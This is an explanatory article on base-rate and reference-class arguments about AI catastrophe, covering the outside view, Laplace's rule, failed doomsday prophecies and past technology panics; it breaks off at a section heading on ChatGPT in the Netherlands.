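# Reference-class and base-rate arguments against AI catastrophe

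## Base rates, reference classes and the shape of the argument

Base-rate arguments against AI catastrophe estimate the danger of advanced AI from the history of earlier technologies, predictions of disaster, and weapons that could have killed most people but did not. The reasoning is that disasters on that scale have been rare, so the estimated chance of one from AI should start low and stay low unless there is strong evidence about AI in particular. A person can reason this way without knowing much about how AI systems work, which is a large part of the approach's appeal and also the usual complaint about it.

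A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of past cases, called the reference class. It serves as an estimate for a new case before anyone considers what is particular to that case. If 3 of the last 100 bridges of a certain type collapsed within ten years, an engineer who knows only a new bridge's type would use a base rate of 3 percent for its collapse in that time.

The word "catastrophe" covers three outcomes here, with quite different histories. Mass death has happened many times, through plague, famine and war, so its base rate is well above zero. Extinction, the death of all humans, has never happened, but if it had, nobody would be alive to record it. Disempowerment means humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. Its closest precedents are conquests of some humans by others, which are not very similar. A low estimate for extinction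 therefore doesn't justify an equally low estimate for mass death or disempowerment, though people often switch between these outcomes when they argue.

### The outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the story that usually introduces the method. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft of the textbook would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, to recall how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken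 more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average.

A few minutes earlier, Fox himself had guessed close to two years. He had known the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast. The team debated the news for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of thinking in this episode. The inside view judges a case by a detailed model of it, built here from the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. The outside view judges it by the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman treats the figure from the class as an anchor, which a forecaster then adjusts. For example, someone guessing the height of a New York woman should start from the average for women in the city, and raise the guess on learning that her son plays center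 for his school's basketball team. Kahneman concedes that the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years was a fluke, and rests the case for the method on more general grounds. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives those grounds, arguing that decision makers tend strongly to see each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past, and that their forecasts are too optimistic when they anchor on their own plans and scenarios.

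The outside view gave the more pessimistic forecast in that story, but in arguments about AI it generally gives the more optimistic one, as a corrective to people who have imagined a disaster in detail. The method can be used this way, but most of the evidence for the method comes from work on overconfident planners.

### Where the method has worked

Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how the idea became a routine for transport planners under the name of reference-class forecasting. It has three steps:

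1. Find a class of past projects, broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new one.
2. Collect the outcomes in that class and turn them into a probability distribution.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For roads, the reference class held 172 completed projects. Four-fifths of them came in no more than 32 percent over budget. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32 percent, and budgets £132 million for a £100 million motorway. For an even chance, she adds 15 percent. Planners may use a smaller markup only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the earlier planners did. The British government adopted these markups in 2004, and reviewers soon applied them to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of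 £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The reviewers used the record of comparable rail projects to estimate that the budget should be £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

Flyvbjerg wrote before anyone could compare those figures with the final cost. He does show that conventional forecasts err by a lot and in a consistent direction. Rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, and seventy years of data on transport projects show no improvement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of major projects in twenty countries in which nine out of ten went over budget. The average of past outcomes does not have to be very accurate to be a better predictor than forecasts like these.

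The method has also done well in forecasting tournaments on world politics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. In the final year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used for a forecast. The use of comparison classes, another name for reference classes, was the only principle significantly linked to better forecasts.

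Ticked boxes are a poor guide to what people were thinking, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) call this evidence "far from decisive" in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, co-written with Tetlock and Mellers. They trained a text classifier to detect comparison classes in the explanations that forecasters had written at the time. In one example, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One speculated about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Over four years of the tournament, the use of comparison classes correlated 0.32 with accuracy, the highest figure for any feature of the explanations they measured. This correlation is still modest and accounts for about a tenth of the variation between forecasters.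 It also cannot show that the habit by itself caused the accuracy, since the best forecasters also differed from the rest in other ways, such as weighing opposing views more and writing at greater length.

Tetlock himself advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting with the inside view. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed the project's findings for the research group AI Impacts and pointed out their limits. Most of the questions closed within a year, which made it possible to score the answers. The organizers also picked questions for which a sensible answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent. The tournaments therefore offer little evidence on whether forecasters can tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, and much of the disagreement over AI extinction is about probabilities in that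 range.

Road planners and tournament forecasters had many similar cases with known outcomes. Advanced AI has none, because there is no record of another civilization building it. Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kokotajlo accepted in 2019 that the tournament results are not direct evidence about such questions. He still recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally, because the skills involved seemed general and because people who call an event unprecedented have often been wrong.

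### What people now call the outside view

Two years later, Kokotajlo had changed his mind, at least about the phrase "outside view". His Center on Long-Term Risk essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, opens with a remark he had heard that people can only study AI takeoff with outside-view considerations, since no one has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful for predicting the next takeoff if there were a long record of past ones.

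He had noticed that people used "outside view" for many different practices. Some meant a frequency in a reference class, which was the original sense. Others meant extending a trend line, deferring to expert surveys or markets, averaging several methods by intuition, or adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias they suspected in their own circle. Some were reporting a gut feeling that the event would be rare and calling it a prior. Others meant only that talk of AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. People had also stretched the term "inside view", and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on his lists for both terms.

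Kokotajlo thinks each of these practices is appropriate in some situations, even the dislike of odd claims, but he objects to giving them the standing of reference-class forecasting. The research supports counting outcomes in a set of similar cases. Someone who says catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have only a hunch that it sounds too strange to be true, which the research does not support. From what he calls a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. Whatever the true figure, people can easily avoid the confusion by saying which method they are using. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which involve fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, much of the AI debate's supposed base-rate evidence consists of analogies to which people have attached numbers.

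### One event, many classes

A forecaster with good data must still decide which reference class to use. Any event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that a thousand people attended but only ten paid to enter. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, a Canadian Boy Scout, was there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if one goes by the whole crowd, 10 percent by the Scouts and 33 percent by the Canadians. Combining the last two classes doesn't help, because Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout in the crowd and there are no others from whom to estimate his chance.

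The puzzle shows a trade-off to which Flyvbjerg gives little attention in his first step. As a reference class narrows, its members become more like the new case, but there are fewer of them, until the class contains only the new case. The closer resemblance therefore comes with less reliable statistics.

Roth and Tolbert show that the difficulty eases for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two models of hospital readmission fit the records equally well but disagree about a large group of patients. The hospital can treat those patients as a new reference class, see how many of them come back, and correct whichever model did worse. Repeating this enough times leaves no two equally well-supported models that disagree about many patients. The procedure doesn't help with a single prediction, and the arrival of advanced AI is a single event. It could be classed as another invention, like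 the steam engine or the telephone, as another weapon, or as the appearance of a more capable species, and each class has its own base rate. When debaters keep answering one class with another that supports the opposite conclusion, the exchange is known as reference-class tennis.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) observe that forecasters without a good reference class can still state a Bayesian degree of belief, which is a probability that expresses how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. But these forecasters cannot present that number as a historical base rate.

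### Arithmetic for things that have never happened

Many reference classes in the AI debate contain no catastrophes. Dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of cases then gives a probability of zero, which is too confident, since a coin that has landed heads three times in a row may still land tails. Statisticians have two standard ways to correct this.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession assumes at the start that every value of the unknown frequency, from 0 to 1, is equally probable. After *s* occurrences in *n* trials, the chance of an occurrence on the next trial is then (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the outcome and one without. When the outcome has never occurred, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on frequencies near 0 and 1, and is equivalent to adding half an occurrence and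 half a non-occurrence. With no occurrences, it gives 0.5/(*n* + 1).

If none of twenty dangerous technologies has caused a catastrophe of the kind in question, Laplace's rule puts the chance for the twenty-first at 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/21, or about 2.4 percent. With two hundred technologies, the figures would be about 0.5 and 0.25 percent. The choice of formula changes the result by a factor of about two, and the number of cases matters much more. Getting a chance of one in ten thousand from these formulas requires thousands of cases without a catastrophe, and a class of dangerous technologies that large will include many that were not very dangerous.

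A base-rate estimate also depends on how the forecaster divides the past into trials. Suppose fifty years have passed without a certain kind of disaster, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of one in the next fifty. If the whole fifty years is a single trial, Laplace's rule gives 1/3. If each year is a trial, it gives 50/101, or nearly one half. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* discusses this problem at length, and adds that the rule does especially badly when the record is still short and there is reason to expect a long wait before the event.

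Tom Davidson found similar "severe problems" when he applied Laplace's rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), replaces the rule with a framework that includes it and the Jeffreys prior as special cases. The forecaster must explicitly choose the chance of success on the first trial, how much weight that starting guess carries against later evidence, when the trials began, and what counts as a trial. Davidson was studying the technology's arrival, not its dangers, but any estimate of the chance of catastrophe from a record without one depends on the same choices, including whether a trial is one technology, one year, or one new AI model.

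The base rate is only a prior, the probability before the evidence about the new case comes in. Evidence moves it by way of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 1/22 is odds of 1 to 21. Suppose a safety test result has a likelihood ratio of three, meaning it is three times as probable if AI will cause the catastrophe as it is if AI will not. The odds become 3 to 21, and the probability rises from 4.5 to 12.5 percent. A reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of one half would instead lower the probability from 4.5 to about 2.3 percent. Reaching even odds would take evidence with a combined ratio of 21 from this prior, or about ten thousand from a prior of one in ten thousand.

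### The argument in four premises

Put together, the common argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI belongs to a class C, such as powerful new technologies.
2. Catastrophe is rare in C, or has never happened there.
3. The frequency of catastrophe in C is the right prior for AI.
4. The evidence particular to AI is too weak to move that prior far.

So the probability of an AI catastrophe is low.

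Hardly anyone disputes that AI is a technology, and for most choices of the reference class C, it is easy to show that AI belongs to C. It is harder to show that C, among all the classes AI belongs to, supplies the right prior. A critic may agree that AI is a powerful new technology and that such technologies have seldom killed millions, and still hold that their record is a bad starting point for estimating the risk from a technology that can plan and act on its own.

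The claims are also in tension. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a prior of 1/22 to about 32 percent, but raises a prior of one in ten thousand only to about one in a thousand. A defender who relies on a small class of close precedents must therefore show that the evidence about AI is very weak to keep the probability low. One who uses a huge class can allow for stronger evidence, but must explain why AI's prior should come from inventions that mostly could not have hurt many people. The argument must also use the same outcome throughout. Counting extinctions to show that catastrophe is rare does not support a conclusion about disempowerment.

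The record of failed predictions bears mainly on how strong the evidence about AI is. If people sound alarms about as often without a real danger as with one, an alarm has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Humanity's record of survival bears on the claim that catastrophe is rare in the reference class C. The claim that AI is unprecedented bears on whether the frequency of catastrophe in C, however carefully counted, is the right prior for AI.

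## Failed predictions of the end of the world

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. One can argue that the warning that AI may kill everyone deserves no more credit than the others. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists modern predictions that industrial technology would destroy civilization, through nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

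The political scientist John Mueller (2026) cites failed predictions by eminent people in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. Soon after the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of life was near and could not be averted. The American ambassador Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything could be. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought each war was worse than the last and expected the pattern to continue. Mueller adds that after the Cold War, people became alarmed about Japan, then China, then terrorism, and now AI.

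These examples make the argument stronger than a list of cranks would, because leading thinkers shared the earlier worries. The support of leading researchers, which people worried about AI often cite, therefore doesn't set their worry apart. And if people keep raising the alarm but about different dangers, the cause may lie in the people who raise it. Temperament, publicity and the appeal of a dramatic story could produce forecasts of doom at a steady rate, even in a perfectly safe world.

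### Miller, Ehrlich and Morgenthau

William Miller, a farmer and former army captain from upstate New York, predicted that the earth would burn in 1843. He based this on a verse in the Book of Daniel, according to which the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took the cleansing to mean the burning of the earth and counted each day as a year, which the University of Virginia Library's *The Second Coming 1843* describes as a common principle of biblical interpretation. He started the count from 457 BC, the accepted date of the prophecy.

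According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, Miller reached this result about twenty-five years before the predicted date but began to share it only in 1831. Joshua Himes later became his publicist, bought the biggest tent in the country for the meetings, and edited two journals. More than 50,000 people came to believe Miller. Himes also printed charts of the calculation. The Clements Library, which holds one, compares its logic to a mathematical equation and notes that nobody could disprove an event that had not yet happened.

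Miller expected the end by March 21, 1844. That day and a revised date in April both passed. A follower then found verses that seemed to allow for a delay of seven months and ten days, which pointed to October 22, and Miller eventually accepted the new date. "Our hopes and expectations were blasted," one believer wrote afterward (quoted in The Independent, 2014). Most followers gave up. A small group decided that Miller had the right day but the wrong place, because the sanctuary was in heaven. This group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

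The biologist Paul Ehrlich had better evidence when he predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, because populations were growing faster than the food supply. Many educated people agreed. According to CSIS, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain four billion people. It now has more than eight billion. Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other places in the 1970s, but far fewer than Ehrlich predicted. Farmers raised their yields with new varieties of wheat and rice, fertilizer and irrigation.

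Ehrlich had also said that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon offered to take that bet, or to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Simon reasoned that scarcity raises prices, and that higher prices reward people for finding more of a material, recycling it or inventing a substitute. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in 1980 the two men bet on whether their inflation-adjusted prices would rise over the next ten years. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

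This bet is weaker evidence against predictions of scarcity than its fame suggests. It concerned metals rather than food, and economists who later reran it over the ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. His famine forecast is better evidence against him, because it had a deadline and was wrong by a wide margin.

Mueller reports that Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential international relations scholars of the twentieth century, wrote in 1979 that the world was moving toward a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Morgenthau thought the international system was too unstable to survive for long. The Cold War ended about a decade later. The Soviet occupation of eastern Europe, the division of Germany and the arms race all ended with almost no fighting.

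Morgenthau was clearly wrong that nothing could be done. We can infer much less from the outcome about how likely the war was, because peace was the most probable result whether the chance of war was 1 percent or 30 percent. Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with dismissing warnings, since people seldom decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about.

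### The forecast that cannot fail

Present-day forecasters of AI doom, unlike Morgenthau, usually give probabilities. Shortly before Mueller's essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it was gambling with people's lives. The science writer Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Gunitsky (2026) collected other estimates in *We're all going to die?*, including 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

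Mueller calls these forecasters "more cagey" than Morgenthau. If everyone is still alive in ten years, he says, they can boast that they were 90 percent right.

The complaint is fair, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance over the next decade and a skeptic gives it 0.1 percent. They then put the chance of survival at 90 percent and 99.9 percent. Someone who found them equally credible at the start should, after surviving the decade, lower her confidence in the first forecaster only from 50 percent to 47 percent. Survival is therefore weak evidence against the first forecast, and it cannot vindicate the skeptic's forecast either.

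A weather forecaster who often announces a 10 percent chance of rain is easy to check, because it should rain on about a tenth of those days. Even if the forecasts were perfectly accurate, ten such days in a row would all be dry 35 percent of the time. A forecast of extinction can't be checked over repeated trials, because extinction can happen only once. Gunitsky does not object to giving percentages for extinction as long as everyone understands that they express subjective confidence, unlike lottery odds. Forecasters who gave percentages would have been easier to refute if they had claimed certainty, but that would not have made them more careful.

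### After the day has passed

Many people believe that failed prophets become more convinced when the world does not end, which would be a reason to distrust anyone who keeps warning of disaster. The usual source for this belief is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that extraterrestrials had told her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, the group did little to win converts before that date, but after the saucers failed to come, Martin reported a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the believers eagerly spread the news.

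Newly unsealed research notes among Festinger's papers are evidence against this story. Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses them to show that the group was recruiting well before the predicted date. Martin was trying to convert high-school students, and one follower was courting a possible publisher for Martin's teachings. The researchers also interfered. The group revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he left the house and told a leading follower who had come out after him that he was struggling with his faith. He then went back in and announced that all his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message that explained the failure. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the group dissolved.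 None of the two dozen volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

Kelly's critics dispute how much depends on the book's account, but they have not shown that it was accurate. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, would have liked more attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. The theory that grew out of the book holds that people are uncomfortable with conflicting beliefs and adjust them to fit. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, point out that it has since been tested experimentally thousands of times. They add that Festinger expected belief to intensify only under certain conditions, and not forever. The theory may well be sound, but the cult is still a poor example of it.

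*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) reviews the published cases and finds that the most common outcome for a group whose prophecy fails is that the group ends. Scholars had thought otherwise partly because surviving groups are easier to study than vanished ones. Groups that base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations, which fits the contrast between Miller's movement and Martin's. The long series of doom predictions may therefore come from new prophets replacing discredited ones, rather than from people who refuse to learn. Listeners still have to decide how seriously to take the latest prediction.

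### What a bad record can show

If a hundred predictions of the end of the world have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/102 chance of coming true. But this estimate depends on how often people make such predictions. Miller's movement alone contributes three failed dates, and Leland Jensen, who led a breakaway Baha'i group, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. If ten more preachers had each set twenty dates that failed, the rule would put the chance at 1/302, even though the world would be no safer.

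It is better to treat a warning as evidence and ask how often people would give one if the danger were real and if it were not. Suppose a powerful new technology has a prior probability of 0.1 percent of killing everyone. Out of 100,000 possible worlds where somebody develops it, 100 are doomed and 99,900 are safe. If people sound the alarm in 90 percent of the doomed worlds and 50 percent of the safe ones, then 90 doomed worlds and 49,950 safe worlds have a warning. Someone who hears a warning is therefore in a doomed world with probability 90/50,040, or about 0.18 percent.

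The result changes with the two rates:

| Doomed worlds with a warning | Safe worlds with a warning | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.18% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.08% |

If warnings are equally common in worlds headed for catastrophe and worlds that are not, hearing one leaves the probability of catastrophe at the prior of 0.1 percent. A history of failed predictions can therefore make a new warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot by itself push the risk below the prior.

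A warning would lower the estimated risk only if warnings were rarer in doomed worlds than in safe ones, as in the last row. This could happen if the worst dangers arrive unnoticed, or if warnings lead people to prevent the disaster. In the second case, the risk is lower because people act on the warning, so ignoring it would raise the risk again.

A skeptic who has shown that warnings of catastrophe are worthless as evidence still needs a separate argument for a low prior. If the prior is the 4.5 percent that Laplace's rule gave for a class of twenty dangerous technologies, worthless warnings don't change it, and few people would find a 4.5 percent risk reassuring if the outcome is extinction.

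The past also supplies only one of the two rates. People in safe worlds often predict doom, but the past contains no doomed worlds, so nobody can look up how often people there predict it. The rate for safe worlds also depends on which warnings count as similar. If any claim that the end is near counts, the rate is close to 100 percent. If a warning counts only when many of the leading experts on a technology say that it may kill everyone and describe how, the rate might be much lower, and the third row of the table would then be closer to the truth.

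Ball gives a reason to doubt that AI developers' warnings are special. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, in which the danger of AI proves their genius. If he is right, developers would still warn of doom in many scenarios where AI is safe. His account fits company publicity better than Coxon, who resigned, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Still, warnings from people who read the same books and work in the same offices are not independent, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one.

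These arguments apply to warnings that a listener has to take on trust because she can't assess the reasons behind them. Once she can examine the reasons, the speaker's track record matters less. For example, a person can see what is wrong with William Miller's reading of the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years without knowing the history of failed prophecies.

### Forecasts that nobody could have recorded

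*Memetic Judo #1* is a forum post that collects replies to people who dismiss AI risk as the talk of doomsday prophets. It first points out that a prediction of extinction can come true only once, and that nobody would be left to record it. Living people will therefore always find that every such prediction has failed, however dangerous the past was.

This objection is sound for predictions of human extinction, because no one would be left to record one that came true. Whether survivors can learn anything from having survived is a harder question. But the objection does not apply to Ehrlich's forecast of famine or Morgenthau's of nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of deaths from famine would have left billions of people to record them, and even a nuclear war would probably have left some survivors. People could therefore have seen either forecast come true, and neither did. The objection also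 does not undermine estimates of the rate of false alarms, since people in a safe world can count the warnings they hear.

Some forecasts of mass death have come true. Mueller begins his list with a claim, common after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Civilization survived, and armies almost never used the poison gas that forecasters expected to destroy it. But the war killed more than fifty million people, so a skeptic can count the prediction as a failure only by judging it on whether civilization ended.

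The skeptic's argument has a problem whichever forecasts the record covers. If it covers every forecast of very large harm, some of them came true, so the skeptic cannot dismiss a new warning by saying that such warnings are always wrong. If it covers only forecasts of extinction, all of them have failed, but no one would be alive to read a record in which one had come true.

### Scripture and science

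Most people who predicted the end of the world did so on religious grounds, and defenders of the AI warnings say that such cases should not count against a scientific forecast. In a passage added to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo sets the religious predictions aside and finds four that a large share of the relevant experts supported. He judges that the prediction that population would outgrow the food supply was false and not really a prediction of doom. The hole in the ozone layer was real, and governments acted on the warnings in time. He also counts climate change and nuclear war as real dangers, which people have so far held off.

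Petillo says that he made this list from memory and that his scoring is partly subjective, so it can't support a percentage. A skeptic would score nuclear war the other way, and the disagreement can't be settled because the Cold War happened only once. The ozone case is the strongest because scientists measured the damage and understood the chemistry, but few of them predicted human extinction. Ehrlich's and Morgenthau's forecasts show that an entirely secular prediction by a respected scholar can still fail badly.

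Some critics think forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like religion than they appear. *The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council, fits stories of AI doom to an old religious pattern in which disillusionment with the present leads to a prophecy, then a time of trials, then a climax with humanity's survival at stake. The resemblance may explain why such stories spread, but it is weak evidence that they are false, because true warnings can fit the pattern too. Asteroids do sometimes hit the earth, for instance, and an approaching asteroid is one of the paper's examples of the climax.

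A more useful test is whether outsiders can check the grounds for a forecast and whether the forecasters respond to what those outsiders find. A reader who commented on *Memetic Judo #1* contrasts private revelations with evidence that anyone can examine, and notes that forecasts about AI have changed with events such as the recent success of generative AI. Miller's date changed too, but only after it had passed, and his followers kept the method that had produced it. Ehrlich's forecast does well on this test because anyone could check the figures for population and harvests, which soon showed that he was wrong. A forecast that passes the test is therefore worth examining, but not necessarily likely.

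### Warnings about earlier AI models

A more recent version of the argument considers only predictions about AI and holds that safety advocates have already raised false alarms. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, told a panel of AI experts in late 2024 that people were starting to discount these predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

The examples usually cited as failed predictions of AI catastrophe are weaker than critics suggest. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about misinformation and similar misuse, though people often recall the delay as a failed prediction of doom. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models gave no date for a catastrophe. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast extends to 2043.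 It is hard to find a prominent person who predicted that a particular model would cause a catastrophe by a given date.

If AI becomes dangerous only at a level of ability that earlier models hadn't reached, then people who fear AI and people who don't would both have expected those models to be harmless, and the fact that they were harmless isn't evidence for either side. It does count against the view that those models were themselves dangerous. Someone who gave each of five successive generations of models a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should have expected only a 59 percent chance of getting through all five without one.

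The charge has more force against proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, placed models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations in a class that might threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above that threshold, for anyone to download. Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, since a rule can be sensible even when the chance of harm is small. But if advocates keep setting thresholds that cover models that turn out to be harmless, outsiders have reason to doubt that they know at what scale models become dangerous.

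People who predict catastrophe can also keep replying indefinitely that the dangerous models are still to come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the disaster. That may be honest, since a person can see where a process leads without knowing how fast it will go, but it also means that no year without a disaster can count against his prediction. Forecasters who expect AI capable of overpowering humanity within ten years run a greater risk of being proved wrong. If no such system exists by the late 2030s, it will be fair to accuse them of crying wolf.

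## Past panics about new technology

Most alarms about new technology have been about harms much smaller than the end of the world. People worried that novels would corrupt the young, that radio would ruin children's health, and that records would put musicians out of work. Skeptics of AI catastrophe like these examples because there are many of them and many now look silly. If people fear almost any important invention, their fear of AI may show only that AI is new and important.

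### Moral panics

In 1972, the sociologist Stanley Cohen called such episodes moral panics. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, summarize how they usually unfold. The media exaggerate a minor incident, and politicians and other public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies. Finally, the authorities introduce punishments, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. Cohen called the people who are blamed "folk devils", and they usually come from groups with little power.

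*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) lists five features that later sociologists used to define moral panics: growing concern, hostility toward the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration of the threat, and a sudden eruption. Under this definition, an episode counts as a moral panic only if the fear exceeded the danger, so calling the fear of AI a moral panic assumes that it is exaggerated. A list of past moral panics also can't show how often alarms are needless, because it excludes the justified ones. Estimating that rate would require starting from all alarms, whether or not they proved justified.

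### Why the alarms keep coming back

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared many of the children to chronic alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940, and one child-study expert complained that radio was an intruder no lock could keep out of the home. Hardly anyone worries about radio drama now.

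The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, starts from Preston's study and argues that such panics recur in a cycle of four stages:

1. **Alarm.** People tend to assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to steer it. When children begin to spend a lot of time with something new, adults connect it with a problem that already worries them, such as youth crime, and respected figures speak out.
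2. **Political demand.** Politicians gain attention by defending children against an industry, which is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. They turn to scientists for the answers.
3. **Slow research.** Researchers have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they begin again with the same broad questions about addiction and violence. Only later do they ask which content affects which children.
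4. **A newer technology.** The public starts worrying about something else before the research can guide policy, and the cycle restarts.

Comic books set off a similar panic. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wrote in 1954 that they contributed to many children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in laws restricting them. Teenagers were still aggressive afterward, and later critics blamed video games and song lyrics for it.

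Orben's cycle helps the skeptic by explaining how an alarm can arise without any real danger, but it doesn't show that the past dangers weren't real. In her account, research never settled the worries about radio, comics or television, and people moved on to the next worry. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a study of such worries, finds that people who have experience with a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. Familiarity could reduce the fear even if the harm were real, so the fading of a panic doesn't prove that it was a false alarm.

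*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) gives technology companies a larger part in the cycle. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence then comes too late for governments to act on, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Orben and Matias propose public registries of harms, and want policymakers to start testing remedies before harm is fully proven. In this account, slow research can hide a real danger as well as prolong a needless fear.

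### ChatGPT in the Netherlands

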